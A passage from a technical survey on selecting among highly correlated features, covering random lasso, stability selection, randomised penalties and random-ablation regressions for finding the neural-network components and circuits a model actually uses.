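For model B, both averages are about 0.37, so the averages differ between the two models. But X2 gets a third of the total credit in model A, even though model A doesn't use it.

The second round reduces X2's share, because X1 is now a candidate more often. But if even a small fraction of fits include X2 without X1, the average for X2 settles at a positive value while the cutoff falls towards zero, so with enough data random lasso keeps X2. This doesn't happen when q₂ equals the total number of features, because every fit then includes X1. In a low-noise simulation with eight features, this setting did best on the validation data in 54 of 100 runs.

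Spreading credit in this way can improve prediction. *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles* (LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk, 2019) analyses averages of ordinary least squares regressions, each fitted to a random subset of observations and features. Under Gaussian assumptions and with the best subset size, a large ensemble predicts as well as ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and also divides credit between near-duplicates.

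### Recording which features were candidates together

A researcher can learn more from random subsets by recording, for each pair of features, how often the selector picks each one when the other is present and when it is absent. The table below illustrates this with idealised numbers. Each feature is again a candidate in half of the fits, and the percentages are out of the fits in which that feature is a candidate.

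| What the output depends on | X1 picked: X2 present / absent | X2 picked: X1 present / absent | Overall: X1 / X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 only; X2 is a near-duplicate | 100% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 50% |
| X1 only; X2 is an exact copy | 50% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 75% / 75% |
| Both, with equal weights | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| X1, and weakly on an uncorrelated X2 | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 100% / 50% |
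| X1 − X2; near-duplicates | 100% / about 0% | 100% / about 0% | 50% / 50% |

X2 has an overall frequency of 50 per cent in three of these cases, so telling them apart requires the joint record. In the first, X2 is an unused proxy that the selector picks only when X1 is missing. In the fourth, it is a weak but real contributor that the selector picks equally often with or without X1. In the last, the model depends strongly on X2, but the selector picks it only when X1 is present, because X2 alone explains just 0.5 per cent of the output's variance.

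The joint record also shows a drawback of leaving out features. With plenty of data, ordinary stability selection would pick X1 in every fit and X2 in none, as in the first row's "present" figures. Leaving out features raises X2's overall selection frequency from 0 to 50 per cent. For exact copies, it raises both frequencies from 50 to 75 per cent, which reduces vote splitting but doesn't favour either copy.

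The first two cases also become harder to tell apart as the correlation approaches 1. Suppose the output is X1 plus noise with variance 1, each fit uses 1,000 inputs, and the selector takes the single feature that best predicts the output. When both features are present, it picks X1 with probability of about Φ(√(n(1 − ρ)/2)), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Correlation | X1 picked when both are present | Overall: X1 / X2 |
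|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% / 50% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99% / 51% |
| 0.999 | 76% | 88% / 62% |
| 0.9999 | 59% | 79% / 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% / 75% |

These are averages over many datasets. In a single dataset, one near-duplicate may have a slight lead by chance. That lead will recur in most of the fits, as it does in ordinary vote splitting, and drawing more random subsets won't remove it. Exact copies can produce the same illusion if the software breaks ties in favour of the earlier column, because it will then always pick X1 when both are present, as if X2 were an unused near-duplicate. The researcher should shuffle the columns before each fit to prevent this.

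Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Accept-Reject Lasso*, argue that stability selection can lose a whole correlated group because selections are split among its members, while random lasso tends to keep redundant members. Their method divides the observations into clusters, runs the lasso on each cluster, and adds back correlated features that the lasso selects together in more than a set number of clusters. These joint selections would distinguish model B from model A. But the method doesn't vary which members of a group are present, so it can't show whether the lasso would have picked an unselected feature if its partner had been absent.

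Recording every pair of features takes many fits. In *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, Liu and Zheng (2026) recommend running enough fits for each pair to appear together at least 50 times on average. Each fit in their experiments used 12 per cent of the features and 40 per cent of the observations, so their formula gives about 5,800 fits per round.

### When a null feature stops being null

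For model A, X2 is a null feature only when X1 is in the regression. In a fit without X1, the best coefficient for X2 is 0.99, so selecting X2 is correct for that fit, even though it counts as a mistake in the full regression.

Leaving out features at random can break an assumption behind the error bounds for stability selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem requires all null features to have the same chance of selection. With plenty of data, the plain lasso meets this requirement for X2 and a feature unrelated to the output, because it selects neither. If each fit leaves out half the features, the lasso selects X2 in half of the fits where it is a candidate but still doesn't select the unrelated feature.

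Liu and Zheng try to reduce the problem by adapting the subsets. Their method, LAMPS, works with any prediction model. After each round, it compares the average prediction of all the fits with the average prediction of the fits that left out a given feature. If leaving out the feature increases the error, LAMPS includes it in more fits in the next round, up to 80 per cent. It finally keeps the features that appear in more than 40 per cent of fits.

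In an idealised version with one used feature, LAMPS provably finds that feature even if it has a perfect copy. It rejects a correlated null feature only if the correlation is below a limit that rises with the number of rounds. In a simulation with decision trees, 500 observations and 100 features, the used feature quickly reached the maximum inclusion rate at every correlation tested. Its proxy was also included more often at first, and later fell below the cutoff only when the correlation was 0.7 or less. Part of the reason is that the maximum keeps the used feature out of at least a fifth of the fits, so a close proxy always has some fits in which it is useful.

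### Extended stability selection

Random lasso gives up the error bound of stability selection. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, keep the selection frequencies and add random feature subsets. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Divide the observations at random into L separate subsamples of equal size.
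2. Divide the features at random into V separate groups.
3. Run the base selector on every combination of a subsample and a group.

After T rounds, a feature's frequency is the number of times the selector picked it, divided by LT. With L = 2 and V = 1, this is the complementary-pairs method of Shah and Samworth. Because the groups cover all the features, every feature is a candidate once per subsample. A feature shares a group with a given near-duplicate about 1/V of the time.

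Beinrucker and colleagues prove a bound for any number of subsamples. Suppose all null features have the same chance of selection and the selector is better than guessing. If τL is a whole number and τ is above q/p, the expected number of false selections is at most

p × (L(1 − τ) + 1) × exp(−L × D(τ, q/p))

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two probabilities are. For 512 features, 16 picks at a time and a threshold of 0.75, the bound is 0.29 with four subsamples and 0.0001 with eight. The corresponding bound for two halves is 1. The improvement comes from requiring agreement among more independent samples, but each sample is smaller, so the selector has less information and may miss used features more often.

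The bound applies only when V = 1. If V is greater than 1, all the subsamples in a round share the same grouping of features, so their selections are not independent. For example, in model A with two halves and two groups, X2 is separated from X1 in about half of the rounds, and in those rounds the selector picks X2 on both halves. If the selections were independent, this would happen in only a quarter of the rounds. Drawing a new grouping for each half would restore independence, but the selector would still pick X2 half the time.

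Beinrucker and colleagues analyse feature subsets with a simpler model, in which each feature has a true score and the selector picks the feature whose score is highest after noise is added. If the noise sometimes takes extreme values, the highest score among very many features is almost always due to noise, and searching a smaller random subset can work better. This problem doesn't arise with normally distributed noise. They assume that the noise is independent between features, so their analysis has little relevance to near-duplicates, whose errors rise and fall together.

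Their simulations had 500 observations and 1,000 features, 20 of which affected the outcome. Ordinary stability selection did not consistently rank more of those 20 features in its top 20 than a plain lasso ranked by coefficient size. When it did, dividing the features into groups generally helped further. Stability selection did better when correlations were limited to neighbouring features than when they extended across large blocks or came from shared factors.

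In tests of the bound without feature groups, the target was an average of less than one false selection. The bound failed in two designs when the selector picked few features at a time. In one, all the features were mixtures of ten hidden factors. In the other, the used features came in clusters, with unused neighbours correlated at up to 0.99. The bound did hold in a similar design where the used features were scattered.

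The clearest numerical gain from feature groups was in prediction. Beinrucker and colleagues selected 1,000 of 48,416 features to classify images of handwritten digits. In one version of the experiment, the error rate fell from 2.1 per cent without groups to 1.6 per cent with ten groups. A near-duplicate of a feature would predict the digit just as well, so the result doesn't show that the method found the right member of each correlated group.

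### Randomising the penalties instead

The randomised lasso of Meinshausen and Bühlmann keeps every feature in every fit but varies the penalties. As *Stochastic Stepwise Ensembles for Variable Selection* (2010) points out, this method and random lasso both run a randomised lasso on many resampled datasets, and differ in what they randomise. The randomised lasso finds

the β that minimises ‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|/Wₖ

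where each Wₖ is a random number between α and 1. The penalty on each feature therefore varies between λ and λ/α. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend an α between 0.2 and 0.8, together with subsampling of the observations.

The randomised lasso, with α = 0.2, ranked all six unshuffled vitamin genes ahead of the shuffled ones, but this only tested it against noise. A simulation in the same paper better tests whether it can separate the features an outcome depends on from their proxies. The outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise, and the plain lasso always selects a third feature, X3, if its correlation with each of the other two is above 0.5. With random penalties, X1 and X2 still had selection frequencies close to 1, but X3's was much lower.

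An example without noise shows how this happens. Suppose the heavy penalty is twice the light one, each is equally likely, and X3 has a correlation of 0.6 with both X1 and X2. The lasso leaves out X3 if 0.6 times the sum of the penalties on X1 and X2 is no more than the penalty on X3. This requires a heavy penalty on X3 and a light one on at least one of the others, which happens in three-eighths of fits. X3's selection frequency therefore falls to 62.5 per cent, while those of X1 and X2 stay at 100 per cent if the penalties are small enough.

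Near-duplicates are different because one can take the other's place. In model A, suppose the light penalty is 0.1 and the heavy one 0.2, using the earlier form of the lasso for two standardised features. The lasso selects only X2 when X1 has the heavy penalty and X2 the light one, and only X1 in every other case. Even with unlimited data, X1 is therefore selected 75 per cent of the time and X2 25 per cent, whereas fixed penalties would give 100 and 0. For exact copies, the lasso always picks the one with the lower penalty, so if the penalties vary continuously, selections are still split between the copies, at 50 per cent each.

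### What the consistency theorem requires

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso can find the right features even when null features like X3 make the plain lasso fail. In a linear model with normal noise, and with suitable penalties and a high enough threshold, stability selection keeps no null features and finds every used feature with a large enough coefficient. The probability of this outcome approaches 1 as the number of features or observations grows.

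The proof uses the same mechanism as the X3 example. Each null feature occasionally gets a heavy penalty while its competitors have light ones, and the lasso then leaves it out. The lasso keeps used features with large coefficients every time. A threshold just below 1 can therefore separate the two groups by how often they are selected.

The theorem assumes that no small set of features comes too close to being redundant. Scale each feature's column to length 1, and let φmin(k) be the smallest value of ‖Xa‖/‖a‖ over all vectors a that involve at most k features. Let φmax(k) be the largest. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call these sparse eigenvalues, but by this definition they are singular values. With s used features, where s is at least 7, there must be some C above 1 for which

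φmax(Cs²)/φmin(Cs²)^(3/2) < √C/κ, with κ at least 9

Near-duplicates make φmin small. For two columns with correlation ρ, taking the difference between them gives

‖X1 − X2‖/√2 = √(1 − ρ)

which is 0.1 at ρ = 0.99. Their sum gives √(1 + ρ), or about 1.41. The left side of the condition is then at least 1.41/0.1^(3/2), or about 45, so C must be above 161,000. With seven used features, Cs² is about 7.9 million. The theorem would need at least that many features, and at least as many inputs, because φmin is zero for any set of columns larger than the number of inputs. With exact copies, φmin is zero and no value of C works.

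The condition is hard to meet even without near-duplicates. For perfectly uncorrelated features, the left side is 1, so C must be above 81 and Cs² above 3,969. The gap that the proof guarantees between a null feature's frequency and 1 is then at most about 1 in 10,800, so the threshold would have to be above 99.99 per cent. 100 subsamples could not measure frequencies that precisely. The theorem also requires the heavy penalty to be at least 75 times the light one, while the range recommended for practice goes up to only five times.

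These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work where the theorem doesn't apply. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulations, random penalties with α = 0.5 helped when many null features violated the irrepresentable condition, for example when ten hidden factors generated all the features. But for a pair like X1 and X2, random penalties can cause the lasso to select the unused feature more often than the plain lasso would, as the calculation with penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 shows.

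## Does intervening on the features inside the model remove the correlation?

Every method so far uses the values that features take on natural inputs, where near-duplicates hardly ever differ. Geneticists can't avoid this problem, because they can't switch thousands of genes on and off at random in the same bacterium. But a researcher can run a neural network many times on the same input, switch off a different random set of features each time, and regress the output on which features were on. Because the sets are chosen at random, the columns of this regression are almost uncorrelated, however closely the features' natural values follow each other.

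### Regression on random ablations

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the candidate features, the inputs and a replacement value, such as zero or the feature's average.
2. Draw a random mask, which has a 1 for each feature that stays on and a 0 for each feature to ablate.
3. Run the model with this mask and record the output.
4. Repeat this for M masks, then fit the lasso with the masks as X and the outputs as Y.
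5. Refit the lasso on many random halves of the masks and compute each feature's selection frequency.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives a way to ablate an SAE feature by encoding the activation, setting the feature to zero and decoding. The comparison run encodes and decodes without changing any features, so the SAE's reconstruction error does not count as an effect of the feature.

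On an input where X1 and X2 are both 1, with mask entries m1 and m2, zero ablation makes model A output m1 and model B output (m1 + m2)/2. The regression therefore gives coefficients of 1 and 0 for A, and ½ and ½ for B. Four runs, one for each combination of mask entries, are enough because nothing else varies. This works even when the natural correlation is exactly 1. It also removes the bias from omitted components, since a component missing from the regression can't be correlated with the coin toss that decides whether X2 is on.

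Random masks also restore the assumption behind Meinshausen and Bühlmann's error bound, which is that null features, those with no effect on the output, are exchangeable. Suppose each feature is on or off independently with the same probability, and some features have no effect under any mask. Swapping the columns of two of these null features then leaves the joint distribution of masks and outputs unchanged. In the 512-feature example, the ten proxies would behave like any other unused feature, and the limit of 0.625 false selections would apply to them as well. But few components of a real network are likely to have exactly no effect. A feature that acts only through interactions can also have a coefficient of zero without being exchangeable with the null features.

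If every mask runs on the same inputs, the selection frequencies show only whether there were enough masks. To learn whether the selection would hold for other inputs, the researcher has to draw new inputs along with the masks.

### What the regressions have found

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fitted ordinary linear regressions to random ablations of image classifiers, with a separate regression for each image. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used the lasso to find attention heads that particular skills depend on. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) used it to rank the heads of a model that passes its internal states to another model. The designs differ greatly in size:

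| Study and model | Components | Ablated in each run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| Shah and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Shah and colleagues, vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |
| Bair and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1,024 | 2% | 100 |
| *See What I See, Know What I Think* | 1,152 | about 5% | 200 |

Shah and colleagues tested their coefficients by predicting the output for new masks. On the ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one component at a time. They also trained a ResNet-18 on images in which a small blue square often marked aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images cut the model's accuracy to 37 per cent. Ablating 25 components chosen using the regressions raised accuracy on those images to 84 per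 cent and barely changed it on ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the coefficients identify parts the model uses, because the researchers had planted the dependence.

Bair and colleagues found that ablating the top five heads for maths lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths problems by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 6 for five random heads. Most of the loss came from two heads. Earlier work on arithmetic had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

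Their method needs 100 runs (each on 100 questions), whereas ablating every head separately takes 1,024. But they also advise trying three mask counts at each of three ablation rates, which takes 1,800 runs if none are reused. The lower places in the ranking are unreliable. With 100 masks, only a third of the top five heads matched the top five from separate ablations, and with 300 masks about half did.

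This design is too small for stability selection. Each head is off in only about two of the 100 runs, and a random half of the runs contains neither of them about a quarter of the time. The lasso can't select the head from those halves, so even a vital head would have a selection frequency of about 0.75 at most. A threshold of 0.9 would keep almost no heads.

### Two features that can replace each other

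Suppose the output is 1 if either of two features is on, and both are on in the intact model. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who ablates one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. With random masks that turn off half the features, the output is always 1 when the first feature is on. When the first feature is off, the output is 1 only if the second is on, so it averages ½. The first feature's coefficient is therefore 1 − ½ = ½, and so is the second's.

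The same calculation for other ways of combining two features gives the following effects of having one of them on:

| Output | Other feature on | Other feature off | Random masks, 5% off | Random masks, half off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either is on | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 only if both are on | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| ½ for each that is on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 if exactly one is on | −1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |

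Half-masks detect the redundant pair, but they produce the same coefficients for three different computations. The researcher can tell these apart by varying the ablation rate or by adding the product m1m2 to the regression. The product's coefficient is −1 in the first row, 1 in the second and 0 in the third.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that circuit-finding methods that corrupt parts of an intact model cannot recover every input to an "either" gate, and that methods that restore parts of a corrupted model cannot recover every input to a "both" gate. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), three circuit-finding methods, including ACDC, failed to find both inputs to an "either" gate in a toy transformer.

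Large models also have redundant parts. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a picture. In one model, for 80 per cent of the pictures, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the score for the right answer. But a linear regression on random groups of ablated heads explained over 77 per cent of the variance on average in each of the ten models. SAE features can be redundant too. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found GPT-2 features that responded to particular names in a task about who received something. With 15 of them ablated together, the model was still correct on 98.4 per cent of prompts.

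Low ablation rates can easily miss redundancy. If each feature is off with probability a, each member of a redundant pair has a coefficient of only a, because it matters only when its partner is off. The standard error of the coefficient is about σ/√(Ma(1 − a)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the coefficient to be three standard errors from zero, the number of runs must be

M = 9σ² / (a³(1 − a))

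With σ = 1, that is 144 runs at a rate of 50 per cent, about 76,000 at 5 per cent and 1.1 million at 2 per cent.

Switching off half of a model's features at once usually breaks it. If an output needs 20 features to be on together, each feature's coefficient is (1 − a)¹⁹, where a is the fraction switched off. That is 0.38 when 5 per cent are off, but only about 1 in 500,000 when half are. A compromise is to leave most of the model on and randomise only a small group. A group of ten features has 1,024 possible on-off combinations, so a researcher could test them all. Clusters of correlated features are natural groups to try, but a feature's backup may be outside its cluster, because features that can replace each other don't necessarily have correlated activations.

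### When later layers compensate

A network's later layers can compensate for an ablation, which hides its effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on another prompt. When the layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit (the model's score for a candidate next word).

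Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Part of the compensation came from normalisation, which rescales the model's internal state to a standard size, so removing one contribution can amplify the rest. They suggest holding the scale fixed during an ablation and avoiding replacing a head's output with zeros, because that changes the scale most.

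Compensation is a serious problem for methods that score one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Three heads play a large part in supplying the name, but ablating all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

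Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on these can tell them apart. Their method ablates the main heads first, then ranks each remaining head by how much its effect has grown. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model, 58 per cent for EAP-IG and 50 per cent for guessing.

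The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already. Random masks do not require this, but they are poor at detecting a head's effect when many other heads can replace it. If all 11 heads were fully interchangeable, a head would matter only when the other ten were off, so its coefficient would be 1/1,024 with masks that turn each head off half the time.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no component switches on to compensate for an ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons in steps from their value for a true statement to their value for a false one. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas later components that switched on after a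 failure should have responded suddenly at some point. Most of these 68 had opposed the main neurons all along, so weakening the main signal also weakened the opposition.

An example from Rushing and Nanda shows what this does to a regression. Suppose an early component P adds 1 to a logit, and a later component N subtracts 0.7 times whatever P adds. Ablating P alone lowers the logit by only 0.3, and ablating N alone raises it by 0.7. With half-masks, N is off in half the runs, so the coefficients are

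P: 1 − 0.7 × ½ = 0.65

N: −0.7 × ½ = −0.35

The regression detects both components with the correct signs. But 0.65 is the effect of P averaged over runs with and without N, while 0.3 is its effect in the model as it normally runs. A researcher should report the ablation rate with the coefficient, because the coefficient depends on that rate.

### What a linear fit leaves out

These examples all involve interactions, which a linear regression cannot represent, but interactions do not bias the coefficients when the masks are independent. An unpenalised regression estimates each feature's average effect over the random states of the others and leaves the rest in the error term. For half-masks, this average is the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. *See What I See, Know What I Think* accordingly describes its linear model as a ranking heuristic, not an assumption that heads act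 independently.

The average can still be zero for a feature that matters, as in the last row of the table of two-feature outputs. Adding every product of two mask entries would catch this case, but 1,024 heads have 523,776 pairs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead fits boosted decision trees to the masked runs and extracts the important interactions from them. When heads were removed from three layers of a Llama model at a time, the sets it selected preserved accuracy better than the lasso's. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers.

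The lasso's linear fit may be enough to find a few important heads. Bair and colleagues compared it with ProxySPEX on maths problems. Ablating the top five heads found by the lasso with 300 runs lowered accuracy by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 points for the top five found by ProxySPEX with 500 runs. The lasso search was also harder because it covered 1,024 heads instead of 96.

The number of runs needed can grow more slowly than the number of features. If only k of N features matter and their effects add up, theory suggests that the number of runs the lasso needs is roughly proportional to k log(N/k). With k = 5, going from 1,024 heads to a million SAE features raises this quantity only from 27 to 61. If 1,000 of the million features matter, the quantity is about 6,900, and many small effects and interactions add noise, which requires more runs. An ordinary regression like Shah and colleagues'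 needs at least as many runs as features.

A different difficulty arises when two SAE features have overlapping directions, because removing the first also changes the model's activation along the second. If the next layer depends only on the second direction, the first feature still gets a non-zero coefficient. Random masks correctly measure this real effect of the first feature's contribution, but the effect doesn't show that the model distinguishes the two features. To investigate, the researcher can encode the edited activation again and check which other features have changed.

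### Should an explanation break natural correlations?

Random masks work by creating combinations of features that natural inputs rarely or never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push a model's activations away from their natural distribution, and distinguished cases where this is harmless from cases where it gives a misleading picture of how the model normally works.

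Intervening on the features can also select the wrong one. Suppose a third model, model C, outputs X1 unless X1 and X2 differ by more than 1, in which case it outputs X2. At a correlation of 0.99, a gap of 1 is about seven standard deviations, so model C behaves like model A on natural inputs. But if both features are 2, setting either one to zero opens a gap of 2 and makes the model output X2. The output therefore stays at 2 when X1 is set to zero and drops to 0 when X2 is. A regression on random masks gives X1 a coefficient of 0 and X2 a coefficient of 2. Every large subsample of the masks would give the same coefficients, even though X2 has no influence on the model's normal behaviour.

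Using averages instead of zeros does not necessarily solve this. Bair and colleagues found that replacing their five maths heads with average values lowered accuracy by 36 points, close to the 41-point drop with zeros. The drop therefore doesn't depend on using zero, but five averages together may also be an unnatural combination. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work reporting that interaction effects in such experiments grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations.

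Statisticians have had the same dispute about input features. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued for breaking correlations. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their argument, attributions that preserve correlations confuse association with causation. A trained model is a function, and we can set its inputs to any values, so we can test directly what each input does. On this view, giving X2 credit in model A is a mistake.

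Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argue the opposite in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). Shuffling one feature's values among the cases breaks its correlations and forces the model to make predictions where it had no training data. They show that this is harmless for a linear regression, because the importance depends only on the feature's coefficient and variance, so an unused feature, whose coefficient is zero, scores zero. But a flexible model can predict almost anything far from its training data, as model C does, and the score then describes behaviour that never occurs in use. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues make the same criticism in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) and propose three methods that reduce or avoid extrapolation.

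Preserving correlations can also show indirect influence that interventions miss. For example, a lender's model may ignore an applicant's ethnicity but use a postcode that tracks it. Changing ethnicity alone would leave the prediction unchanged, but an auditor may still want to count ethnicity as an influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the disagreement over whether to count indirect influence and notes that both approaches have drawbacks. Preserving correlations requires modelling how the features are related, while breaking them tests the model on inputs outside its usual data.

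Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the application. Finding out which near-duplicate a fixed model uses requires some intervention, but it can be small. Suppose the researcher replaces X2 with another value that naturally occurs alongside the same X1. At a correlation of 0.99, X2 typically moves by about 0.2. This changes model B's output by about 0.1 and leaves the outputs of models A and C unchanged. Noise could easily hide an effect of this size in a regression on natural inputs, but here the researcher runs the same input twice and changes only X2, so even a small difference is visible.

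Such changes get smaller as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.9999, X2 typically moves by only 0.02. When two features are exactly equal on every natural input, any intervention that separates them puts the model in a state that no natural input produces.

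## What have subsampling and error control shown on real internal components?

Researchers have applied subsampling and formal error control to channels in image classifiers, edges in language-model circuits and SAE features. These methods can make a selection more repeatable or limit some kinds of statistical error. But no published experiment seems to have checked whether stability selection or random lasso finds the correlated internal features that a network is known to use.

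### Voting on the parts of a circuit

A circuit can change noticeably when the researcher resamples the inputs, as Méloux and colleagues found. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a procedure that works with any method that takes a set of inputs and returns a set of components:

1. Collect inputs that show the behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles.
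2. Delete each input independently with probability d, and run the circuit-finding method on the rest.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 random deletions and count how often the method includes each component.
4. Mark a component "in" if its chance of inclusion is above a threshold τ, and "out" if its chance of exclusion is above τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the components marked "in". Because 1,000 votes only estimate a component's chance of inclusion, Anani and colleagues apply a statistical test corrected for the number of components. With 3,840 components and τ = 0.95, a component needs about 980 of the 1,000 votes.

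The procedure closely resembles stability selection, with the circuit-finding method as the base selector. What it guarantees is different.

### A guarantee about edits

The theorem compares the original dataset with any other that differs from it by at most r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one input. The radius r is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

For τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the radius is 1.

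To see where the formula comes from, suppose a researcher replaces one crocodile photograph. Each random deletion removes that photograph with probability 0.6, and the method then runs on the same inputs as before, so the replacement can change a component's chance of inclusion by at most 0.4. A component that started above 0.95 stays above 0.55, so it is still included in a majority of runs. With r edits, the chance of deleting all the edited inputs is dʳ, and the component keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − dʳ) is at least ½. Solving for r gives the formula.

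The proof establishes that the majority decision doesn't change after the edits, but the theorem is worded more strongly. It states that a component marked "in" will still be marked "in", which can be false. Suppose the circuit-finding method includes a neuron unless the inputs contain one particular odd photograph. Without that photograph the neuron's chance of inclusion is 1. After someone adds it, the chance falls to 0.6, which is below τ, so the procedure would abstain.

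The guarantee can hold for a component that the model doesn't use. A method that ignored its inputs and always returned the same ten neurons would have all ten certified. If a method picked the unused near-duplicate X2 in model A on every subsample, the procedure would certify X2 too. The correction for 3,840 components limits only errors from using a finite number of votes. Stability selection's error bounds do limit false selections, but strong proxies can violate the assumptions behind them.

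For the language tasks, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts and deletion rates of up to 0.99, which gives a radius of up to 59. At that rate, subsamples contain one prompt on average, and 37 per cent of them are empty. If the method returned no edges for an empty subsample, no edge could get more than 63 per cent of the votes, and none would be certified. The procedure must therefore handle empty subsamples in some other way. If it redraws them, the deletions are no longer independent, and the formula overstates the radius. Replacing 59 of the 100 prompts could then change 71 per cent of an edge's votes, enough to overturn a vote of 95 per cent. This problem doesn't affect the image experiments, because 50 photographs and a deletion rate of 0.6 almost never produce an empty subsample.

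### Smaller circuits and higher accuracy

In the main image experiments, Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in the classifier ResNet-101. The components were channels, and the base method kept the highest-scoring share in each layer. For GPT-2 small, the components were edges and the base method was EAP-IG. They measured each circuit's accuracy with the rest of the network switched off. The table gives the best accuracy at any circuit size, with the share of components kept in brackets.

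| Network and test | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| GPT-2 small, who received an item | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| GPT-2 small, a harder version with distracting clauses | 79% | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |
| GPT-2 small, completing a range of years | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |

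The image results need careful interpretation because the researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 per cent. The ImageNet test also reused the images used to find the circuits. The problem is clearest in the second row, where the full network got 7 per cent of the crocodile photographs right and the certified circuit got 94 per cent. With such different results, the circuit isn't a faithful account of how the network handles these photographs.

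The gain in accuracy also depends on which score the base method uses. Certification raised accuracy on ImageNet by 12 percentage points with a gradient-based relevance score, but by one or two points with average activation or average rank. On a vision transformer, the accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points.

On GPT-2 small, the main benefit was smaller circuits. Tuning may explain part of this, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of threshold and deletion rate for each task and reported the most accurate one. The ordinary method had no such settings to tune.

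Across 40 repeats of the whole voting procedure with different random deletions, the certified circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.97. This shows that 1,000 votes are enough to settle most decisions for a given set of images. Repeating the vote on the same images is a much easier test than drawing new ones.

The strict threshold seems to matter, since circuits made of every channel with more than half the votes were less accurate than certified circuits on all five image benchmarks. But in the language-model circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, a majority rule worked better than a strict one, and it preserved nearly all the accuracy in their smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement. The base selectors may explain the difference, because pruning edges one at a time can remove one of two redundant routes, while keeping the top-scoring components can preserve both.

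### Why a top-scoring cut treats correlated features differently

A top-scoring cut scores each component and keeps the highest. A component's score does not depend on whether the method has already kept a near-duplicate, so if X1 and X2 both score well above the cut, the method selects both on almost every subsample. In contrast, X2 adds little to the lasso's fit once the lasso has selected X1, which causes the vote splitting that Faletto and Bien analyse.

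At a correlation of 0.99, different base selectors would typically pick these features:

| Base selector | Model A, which uses only X1 | Model B, which uses both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso with plenty of data | X1 | Both |
| Lasso with little data | Varies between subsamples | Varies between subsamples |
| Cut on correlation with the output | Both | Both |
| Cut on gradient-based attribution | X1 | Both |

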